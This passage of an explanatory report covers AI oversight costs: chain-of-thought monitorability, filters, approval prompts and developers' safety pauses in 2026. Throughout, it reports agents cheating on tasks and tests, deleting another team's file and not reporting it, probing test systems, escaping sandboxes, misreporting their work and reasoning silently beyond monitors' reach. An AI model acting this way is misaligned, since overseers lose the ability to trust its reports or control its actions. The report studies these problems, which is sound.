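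Pachocki agreed that monitoring was getting harder, but denied that changes in architecture were the cause. *An Alien Mind*, which he published on 6 September, gives three other causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And improvements in pre-training have made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

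After the release, Greenblatt gave a more direct reason for concern. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes him as saying that Astra appeared to solve hard competition maths "entirely in its head". Looping and Pachocki's third cause explain this equally well, so it cannot settle who was right about the design. But it suggests that limiting the number of layers is not enough to keep difficult reasoning visible.

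The dispute was awkward for Pachocki. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that he co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to test and report monitorability, and that under Europe's code of practice such reports are now filed with regulators. OpenAI largely did what the paper asked on disclosure, measuring the decline in monitorability and announcing it on the day of release. The paper also asked developers to let the results influence the launch decision, but whether OpenAI did so is harder to assess without knowing what result would have stopped the launch.

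### Why better prediction can make reasoning less visible

In November, OpenAI's researchers tested the possible causes more systematically. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect measures of monitorability: how capable a model is without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Better pre-training and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Later training with rewards, and training on other models' text, could increase control over the chain of thought. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

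Pachocki co-wrote the study, and its finding about architecture qualifies his defence. It shows that design can matter, though not that Astra declined because of its design. The finding about pre-training is more troubling commercially, because a developer can avoid looping but can hardly stop making its models better at predicting text.

Developers measure that skill by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If the model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

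Human writing leaves out many intermediate steps, which probably explains the link. Suppose a training document reads: "Ordered 3 March, returned 9 April, thirty-day limit. Refund refused." To give "refused" a high probability, the network has to work out that 37 days have passed, with no written subtraction to copy. As a network improves at predicting such text, it gets better at doing the missing steps internally. An early version of the shop's refund agent might have had to write out the date calculation, but a later version could get it right without writing anything.

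draganover's post collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity are better at working without written reasoning. It calls on all frontier developers to publish data on this relationship in their own models, as OpenAI has. A correlation across models cannot show how much of the gain in this ability comes from better prediction alone, since newer models also differ in size, data and design. Models that can reason silently may not always do so, but their ability to do so removes the main guarantee in the 2025 paper, that models had to write out their reasoning.

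Later training sometimes makes reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that rewarding correct answers can do this as a side effect, depending on the training data. Tasks of medium difficulty improved monitorability, while very hard ones brought negligible gains. Letting the model train on longer text sometimes improved performance but reduced the gain in monitorability. Frontier developers want models that can do long and very hard tasks, so their models may gain less monitorability this way than others.

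### Training a model to write informative reasoning

Developers could also make informative reasoning a goal of training. One way is to reward the model whenever a monitor reading its reasoning correctly predicts its behaviour, but earlier attempts brought limited and inconsistent gains. This approach also requires developers to know in advance which behaviours they want to catch. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding reasoning that reveals what the answer will be, which requires neither a monitor nor a list of bad behaviours.

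The model first answers the same question several times, producing a chain of thought and an answer each time. The software then checks how probable each answer is after its own chain of thought and, for comparison, after all the chains in the group. Leaving aside an adjustment for the length of the answer, the reward is:

reward = log(probability of the answer after its own reasoning) − log(average probability of that answer after all the chains)

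Suppose the refund agent reasons about the torn coat four times. In two chains of thought, it discusses the tear and becomes 90 per cent likely to answer "approve". In the other two, it focuses on a missing receipt and becomes 10 per cent likely to do so. The average is 50 per cent, so a chain about the tear that ends in "approve" earns a reward of log(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.59. If the agent writes only "I will consider the policy carefully" in all four chains, and the probability of "approve" stays at 50 per cent, the reward is zero.

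Anwar and colleagues concentrate the training on the less informative chains, so that the model can't raise its average by improving the ones that are already clear. They also penalise the model if a given chain starts to lead to different answers. Without that penalty, training could produce a private code in which, for instance, a harmless phrase means "refuse".

In their main test, they started with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and trained it to reason more briefly, as a developer might do to save money. Another language model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for how complete and how legible it was. On a set of difficult science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Anwar and colleagues then applied their method to see how much of the loss they could recover, and how much of the saving in tokens they would have to give back:

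| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| Broad exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Suppose training had cut a typical chain of reasoning from 1,000 tokens to 600. Keeping 80.2 per cent of that saving would bring the chain back up to about 679 tokens, so there would be 13 per cent more tokens to pay for than in the shortest version. Performance on the exam questions and the mathematics stayed the same or improved, so the method used more computing but did not reduce capability on these tasks. It worked least well on competition mathematics, where the reasoning is presumably hardest to follow.

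Longer text does not explain all of the benefit. Another experiment used a small programming model whose reasoning rarely revealed when its code passed the visible tests but would fail hidden ones. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4 per cent of these failures before the new training and 37.4 per cent afterwards, so it still missed most of them. False alarms rose from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. When the researchers rewarded longer reasoning instead, the monitor caught only 3.9 per cent of failures, although the reasoning was about as long as after the new training.

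A model could also earn the reward with a chain of thought containing only "I will approve this", which predicts the answer perfectly and explains nothing. The better ratings for completeness suggest that the model did not simply do this, but a language model gave those ratings, and a stronger model under heavier training might learn to do it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compares three other ways of training for monitorability, on models with 4 to 24 billion weights. All these models are much less capable than frontier models, in which silent reasoning is a greater problem. A developer would also have to add a training stage and check that it had not undone the effects of earlier ones.

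### Why customers don't see the full reasoning

Even when the reasoning is informative, the shop's manager may never get to read it. OpenAI has hidden most of its models' reasoning from customers since it launched its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Its stated reasons at the time included competitive advantage, user experience and keeping the reasoning useful for monitoring.

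The competitive worry is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The final answer to a maths problem may be a single number, while the reasoning behind it can run to thousands of words and gives the smaller model a worked example to imitate. DeepSeek showed how valuable such examples are by fine-tuning several small models on about 800,000 examples generated largely with its own R1 model, most of them worked reasoning. One with 7 billion weights then scored 55.5 per cent on the mathematics competition that DeepSeek had used to measure R1-Zero's progress, beating an earlier reasoning model more than four times its size. According to Kahn, American developers and the US government have accused Chinese companies of copying frontier models in this way, including their reasoning.

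Pachocki maintains that preventing distillation was only a secondary reason for hiding the reasoning. His main concern was that customers who saw it would complain about anything rude, alarming or embarrassing, putting OpenAI under pressure to train the model to write something nicer. The argument is sensible, but the commercial motive also favours hiding the reasoning, so we can't tell from that decision which motive mattered more. The two motives would favour different choices about looping. Kahn notes that reasoning inside the network is harder for competitors to copy, which a company would welcome if it cared mainly about copying, but not if it cared mainly about monitoring.

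Secrecy also reduces demand for readable reasoning, because a customer who cannot compare two developers' chains of thought before choosing a model has little reason to accept the monitorability tax from either. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give outside experts access to the reasoning and publish four measures: how natural it is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems with it, and how much better they do with it than without it. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none had published all four.

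## Does keeping AI under human control make it less capable or less profitable?

The effect of human control on an AI system's capability and profitability depends mostly on the kind of control. Filters that block dangerous requests now add about 1 per cent to the computing a model needs, and developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests with little loss of capability if they do it carefully. Having a person approve every action reduces the system's value far more, because it uses up the time that customers bought the AI to save.

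### Microsoft's case for limited systems

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has said more plainly than most executives that keeping AI under control means giving up some capability. He described himself to Albergotti as an accelerationist, but called this a tough trade that humanity has never had to make before. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) says he wants to build systems that each tackle a particular kind of problem, with "real restrictions on autonomy". He expects these to be easier to contain than a single system that can do everything and keeps improving itself.

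His main example is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft that solved 85 per cent of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved about 20 per cent. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) explains that MAI-DxO makes a general-purpose model play a panel of doctors who question one another and consider the cost of each test. Using OpenAI's o3, one version was about as accurate as o3 alone but ordered tests costing 70 per cent less, and a more expensive version reached the 85 per cent. The doctors had to work without reference books or colleagues, which makes the gap look larger than it would be in a hospital.

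A narrow job and a fixed procedure therefore made the AI better, which supports Suleyman's position. But the procedure depended on a powerful general model, so the example does not show that a developer can do without one.

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published on 14 September 2026, turns these ideas into rules for the company's own "MAI" models. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), a model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways that people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if it finishes the job. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that the draft also bars models from hiding their reasoning.

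Microsoft has risked little so far by making these commitments. It opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and planned to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027 (Tilo, 2026, *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*). The code binds Microsoft's own models but not the other models the company hosts (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*), so a customer who finds an MAI model too restricted can choose a rival's model and still pay Microsoft to run it.

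It is impossible to tell from the models Microsoft has already released whether the code will reduce capability. Microsoft AI advertises MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model, as competitive at reasoning and among the best on a programming test, at a mid-range price. That claim is marketing, and the company announced the model before it published the draft code. If MAI models do trail the frontier, other factors could explain it. Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had capped the size of the models it could train, Fortune (2025) reported. Suleyman also said that the company trained MAI-Thinking-1 on "clean and commercially licensed data", according to TechRadar, which probably excludes much of the text that rivals use. A fair test would compare two versions of one model, one trained with the code's restrictions and one without.

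### Would freer systems win anyway?

More radical accelerationists object to giving up any capability at all. Albergotti cites a manifesto in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and likens the resulting deaths to murder. The objection has force when a control delays something useful. If a diagnostic tool would save 1,000 lives a month, three extra months of testing would lead to 3,000 deaths, and the testing would have to prevent at least that much harm to be worthwhile. But the quoted passage leaves out any deaths from accidents. The objection also doesn't apply to controls that cause no such delay, such as a spending cap on an AI agent that issues refunds.

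Suleyman worries more about competition. He concedes that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, which is the same collective action problem that the race models describe.

Some researchers had hoped to make AI safe by having it only recommend actions, leaving a person to decide whether to take them. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would displace these advisory systems even if no competitor was reckless, partly because people are slow. A system that waits for a person is useless in high-speed trading and at a disadvantage in most other businesses.

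Branwen also argued that agents would give better advice. Skill at choosing actions helps with thinking, because an agent can decide what to look up, which data to learn from and when to stop working on a problem. An advisory model would read the email about the torn coat and recommend a refund. An agent could notice that the photo was blurred, ask the customer for another and check the order history before deciding.

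Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that advanced AI had to be a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he described AI as a collection of services, each of which does a defined task with limited resources and time. A translation service, for example, does not need plans that extend beyond the document. Broad ability would come from many services, including some that develop new ones, while people decided what to use them for. The shop could buy separate services to read emails, apply the refund policy and make payments, and none of them would need goals of its own. If Drexler is right, developers can automate most valuable work without giving any one system much freedom.

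Branwen's forecast has held up well for programming. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, launched Copilot in 2021 as a tool that suggested the next lines of code for a programmer to accept or ignore. By 2025 it also offered an agent that could take on a whole task, edit files, run tests and submit the result. Microsoft's own MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which runs inside Copilot, is also agentic, so Microsoft sells a fair amount of autonomy even though it wants to restrict it. The claim about better thinking looks right too, because R1-Zero improved a lot at mathematics when DeepSeek let it find its own way to the answers.

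Drexler was wrong, or at least early, about the structure of the market. Companies still use specialised models for jobs such as transcription, but the same general model now translates documents, writes software and handles refunds. He was closer to right about how companies use general models. An agent typically receives one task, a set of tools and a budget, and stops when the task is done. GitHub's agent submits its code for a person to review before it becomes part of the product.

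Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how common such limits are. Of the actions agents took through the company's API, 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of actions, and only 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible. These figures are rough, because Claude made the judgements from the traffic and Anthropic could not see what customers did with the results. They still suggest that buyers have chosen agents over advisers but kept limits on what the agents can do.

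Those limits may not last, because businesses will stop checking agents that rarely make mistakes. Dropping the checks is sensible for refunds, but less sensible where a rare mistake would mostly hurt people outside the business.

### What safety training costs

In early measurements, the alignment tax shrank as models grew. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed a long set of example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before each request. Small models then did slightly worse on some tests, but the largest, with 52 billion weights, lost essentially nothing. The following year, Anthropic's researchers found a similar pattern when they trained models on human ratings. The small models became worse at a wide range of tasks, while the large ones did as well as before or better.

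InstructGPT is the usual example of a negative tax, but Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the training also made the model worse at some tests of reading comprehension and at translating French into English. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in, and people liked the answers just as much. Training the largest version this way took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to pre-train GPT-3. Leike's estimate of 5 to 20 per cent was higher because it also covered staff and human raters.

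Reasoning models revived the problem. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with an open 32-billion-weight model that other researchers had trained to reason at length. The reasoning training had undone much of the model's earlier safety training, raising the share of harmful requests it answered from 16.7 to 60.4 per cent. Huang and colleagues then tried to restore the refusals by training the model either on examples with full reasoning or on blunt refusals with almost no reasoning before them.

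| Version | Harmful requests answered | Average score on three reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| After examples with full reasoning | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| After blunt refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |

Training on the blunt refusals made the model almost perfectly safe by this measure but about half as good at hard problems, so no company could sell it. The model may have learned from these examples to reason less about everything, including mathematics.

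Later work suggests that much of this loss came from crude training. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, trained models on 1,000 carefully chosen examples to reason about safety policies before answering. Safety scores rose by an average of 40 per cent, while reasoning scores fell by 1.1 per cent. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained a small add-on and left the model's original weights unchanged. Their models became about as safe as fully retrained ones and kept their reasoning ability.

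All of these studies used models well below the frontier, and they mostly tested whether a model refuses harmful requests, a behavior that is simple to teach. Training an agent to stop when told to, or to stay within a vague instruction over several hours of work, may reduce its capability by more or less than refusal training does, and refusal scores are little help in predicting which.

### What filters cost

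A developer can also add a filter without changing the model itself. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check requests and answers for dangerous content, increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent and wrongly refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. Anthropic reported that the successor, Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026), added about 1 per cent to the computing needed and wrongly refused 0.05 per cent of requests.

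If a developer spends 40 cents of every dollar of revenue on running its models, the 2025 version would add 9.5 cents to that cost, a painful cut in profit. The 2026 version would add less than half a cent. Out of a million ordinary requests, the number wrongly refused would fall from 3,800 to 500.

The engineering took about a year, so any figure for the alignment tax can go out of date quickly, usually because the tax has fallen.

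### What asking permission costs

The delay from asking permission is harder to reduce, because it depends on a person. Suppose an agent needs 20 approvals to check a month of the shop's refunds, and the manager needs ten seconds for each. That takes just over three minutes of her time. But if she is busy with customers and takes five minutes to notice each request, the agent sits idle for an hour and forty minutes, and a faster model would not shorten that wait.

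In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. A careful person would also approve 93 per cent of requests if 93 per cent were fine, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless.

You can't tell from the approval rate whether a reviewer is paying attention. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them would do real damage, a careful clerk might refuse 70, including 9 of the 10 dangerous ones, while a bored clerk might refuse 70 more or less at random and catch fewer than one dangerous request on average. Only the careful clerk controls the agent, but both have a 93 per cent approval rate and a complete record of human oversight.

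When requests are constant, automation bias tends to turn the careful clerk into the bored one, especially since refusing means working out what the agent should do instead. Each request also shows only one step. A clerk might reasonably let the agent export a customer list, and later let it send a file to an outside address, without noticing that the file is the list. If something then goes wrong, the company can use the record of her approval to show that a human was in the loop, and the clerk takes the blame for a decision she hardly made.

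Many experienced users stop approving individual steps. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work the agent does after each user message), compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

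That is plausible, and would be a better use of attention than clicking through approval prompts. But the people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting, or more skilled, from the start. A user who no longer approves each step also has to interrupt the AI in cases where a beginner would have refused permission. Watching also suits programming better than issuing refunds, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit.

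The agent can help people keep control by recognising when it needs help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Users are also likely to give more thought to a question about what they want than to a request for permission to run one more command. But this kind of control fails when the agent is confident and wrong, because it depends on the agent recognising when it is unsure.

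Limiting what the agent can reach is a more dependable way to cut the number of permission requests. In Anthropic's internal use, running Claude Code in a sandbox that restricted its access to files and the internet cut these requests by 84 per cent, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that could do no harm outside the sandbox. With the same reduction, a manager who used to get 100 requests a day would get 16 and might read each one.

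Anthropic's auto mode goes further and lets another AI model decide most of the remaining cases. In the company's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions, which hardly slows anyone down. It also missed 17 per cent of a small set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. This is a clear improvement for users who had switched approvals off entirely, but it could well be worse for those who check each action carefully. A business may not know how carefully its staff check.

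### Are more capable models harder to direct?

If models became harder to direct as they became more capable, control would get more expensive with every generation, and cheap filters would do little to offset that. One way to look for such a trend is to count how often agents cheat. Cheating here means reaching a goal in a way the task did not allow, regardless of intent.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

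| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

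The models that cheated least are among the most capable on sale, so greater capability does not by itself make a model disobedient. At least in these tests, developers improved capability and obedience together. Anthropic's cheating rate fell from 14.1 per cent with Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent with Opus 5.5, and every Gemini 4 model cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

We can't conclude from the ranking that greater capability caused the lower rates, because the companies differ in many other ways. OpenAI may have spent more on training against cheating, or its models may understand better what users want. Its models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models are getting better at this. A cheating rate also doesn't measure what the developer gave up to achieve it. For example, a model that abandoned every difficult task would rarely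 cheat, but customers would strongly dislike it.

There are also more ordinary reasons for caution. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences near the top mean little. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is awkward when OpenAI comes first, although the company has a written policy on conflicts of interest. The order also changes on a different test, where Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in the material an agent reads. That test might matter more to a shop that lets strangers email its refund agent.

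Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found no clear trend in either direction. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers hacking exercises in which models had to find a hidden string of characters within set rules. All five models sometimes tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1 per cent. AISI concludes that training methods, and not only raw ability, matter a great deal. This fits Gray Swan's results and means that the outcome depends partly on developers' choices.

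Even if models cheat no more often, their cheating could become more dangerous as they grow more capable. One of AISI's exercises was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. It failed because those systems were secure. A weaker model would probably have given up or tried something cruder. The people overseeing a model also cannot count on it to report its cheating. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they said it was wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating.

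The cheapest way to control a model is to give it instructions, but this works only in part. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and varied what they were told about the rules. The strictest wording, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than without one. Some cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the testing system itself, which is arguably worse.

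The same experiment shows how control can seem to reduce a model's capability more than it does. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. A developer that trained its model to follow the rules might see its score on such a test drop by up to 15 percentage points without any loss of real ability. Buyers who compared the published scores would then rate the more obedient model lower, unless somebody had checked how its rivals got their scores.

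## What have developers done when safety cost them speed or sales?

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop development if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI shelved a finished model that September, and Anthropic announced in November that it had put off training its next model. Decisions like these are better evidence than policy documents of how developers weigh safety against sales. But only a handful are public, and most have a commercial explanation as well as a safety one.

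### Two retreats

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, on 25 March 2025 and offered it to people with free accounts within days. In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish safety reports for all significant new models. Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had tested the model but had not published a report because the release was "experimental". Google published its first safety report on the model about three weeks after the release, and outside experts complained that the report was thin and did not mention Google's own safety framework.

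Google may have meant the label sincerely, since developers do use early releases to find faults. But the label also let Google compete for users for three weeks before outsiders could see its test results. OpenAI also launched GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

Anthropic removed a commitment to pause training from the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy published on 24 February 2026, as Shapero reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026). The policy, first published in 2023, had required the company to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections,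 the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

According to TIME magazine, Anthropic would still slow down if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The race models partly support this argument, but the old promise was valuable mainly because it applied when stopping would hurt the company. Under the new policy, Anthropic is freest to continue when it has fallen behind, which is when it is most tempted to cut corners on safety. On the other hand, a promise the company expected to break would have protected nobody and might have misled any government that relied on it.

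Anthropic publicly justified the change on safety grounds, but it may also have had a commercial reason. Its revenue was growing more than tenfold a year, and a pause of unknown length would have put that growth at risk. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### The incidents of summer 2026

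In June the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 customer by customer because of security concerns, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). In July OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its agents had taken unauthorised actions.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing its AI training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Anthropic disclosed on 1 September that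 it had also paused some training, along with outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

During its pause, OpenAI still sold what it had already trained. It released GPT-6 Astra, the model whose hacking ability had worried it, sixteen days after announcing the slowdown. It also added more monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of this monitoring at about 20 per cent, far more than the 1 per cent that Anthropic's latest filters add.

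### Executives ask for a slowdown

In response to the incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Amodei and Pachocki also signed, and Fortune (2026) reported that both their companies endorsed the letter within hours. Some people in the industry thought the letter had led directly to the training pauses.

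In September the executives went further. Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that this followed resignations, widely shared warnings from former researchers, and disclosures about agents working together to break out of their sandboxes. According to Outlook Business, Pachocki argued that AI labs could not deal with the risks alone and called for common safety standards.

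These proposals mostly depended on other people acting too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) summarised his September plan in three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees.
2. Democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together.
3. The United States seeks coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The other two need governments.

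Both companies were preparing to sell shares, Anthropic within two months and OpenAI by 2027. It is hard to tell whether this made them more or less willing to support a slowdown. Investors might dislike talk of one. But a pause that applied to everyone would let the leading companies keep selling their existing models without spending billions to stay ahead, and would make it harder for weaker competitors to catch up. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that heavy use of Astra had forced it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, and training less would free chips for paying customers.

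Some outsiders had doubted the companies' sincerity for months. In June, Anthropic had already suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on missile treaties. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not believe the call to slow down was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

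Even executives who sincerely wanted to pause would have to trust one another to do it. Anthropic acknowledged in June that a pause would hold only if the leading labs joined and could prove that they had slowed. Outsiders cannot easily see whether a company has stopped a training run, which is one argument for evaluators who work inside it. Amodei opposes a complete stop, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how long he would wait while a rival kept going.

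By the end of November, the calls for a slowdown had produced some new oversight but no joint pause. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture were working inside Anthropic. A White House accord had recommended similar arrangements to the rest of the industry, and the US government had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei was still asking for legislation, and Altman and Brockman were proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

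### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made a more concrete sacrifice on 28 September, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had become worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had or had not done. It had also become worse at asking permission before continuing with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. A refund agent with these faults might log in to a courier's website without permission, then tell the shop's manager that it had checked a photo it never opened.

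Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is much of what customers pay for in an agent, so making the model more capable conflicted directly with controlling it. Jain was mild in public, saying in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

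Shelving the model made customers who wanted OpenAI's top model wait about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned, depending on when in October it would have launched. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. It still sold two other models from the same generation as the shelved one, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra (Keverenge, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

The replacement also had faults. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, a problem similar to one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI may therefore require only that a new model behave about as well overall as the one already on sale. That would prevent safety from getting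 worse but would not guarantee any particular level of safety.

Early testers complained that GPT-6.2 got stuck in unproductive loops and stopped before finishing tasks. It might have stopped early because OpenAI had trained it to be less persistent, but nobody has shown this. OpenAI thought some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

OpenAI may have had other motives for shelving GPT-6.1. It announced the decision the day before AI executives met President Trump, when a show of restraint was especially useful. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes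 sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, in the same piece, welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. He also warned that training a model to pass the tests it had failed might not fix the underlying problem.

That September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the model's reasoning was less informative, but shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it behaved worse. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that bad behaviour in tests can stop a launch more easily than a loss of understandability can. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

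### Moonshot removes training data

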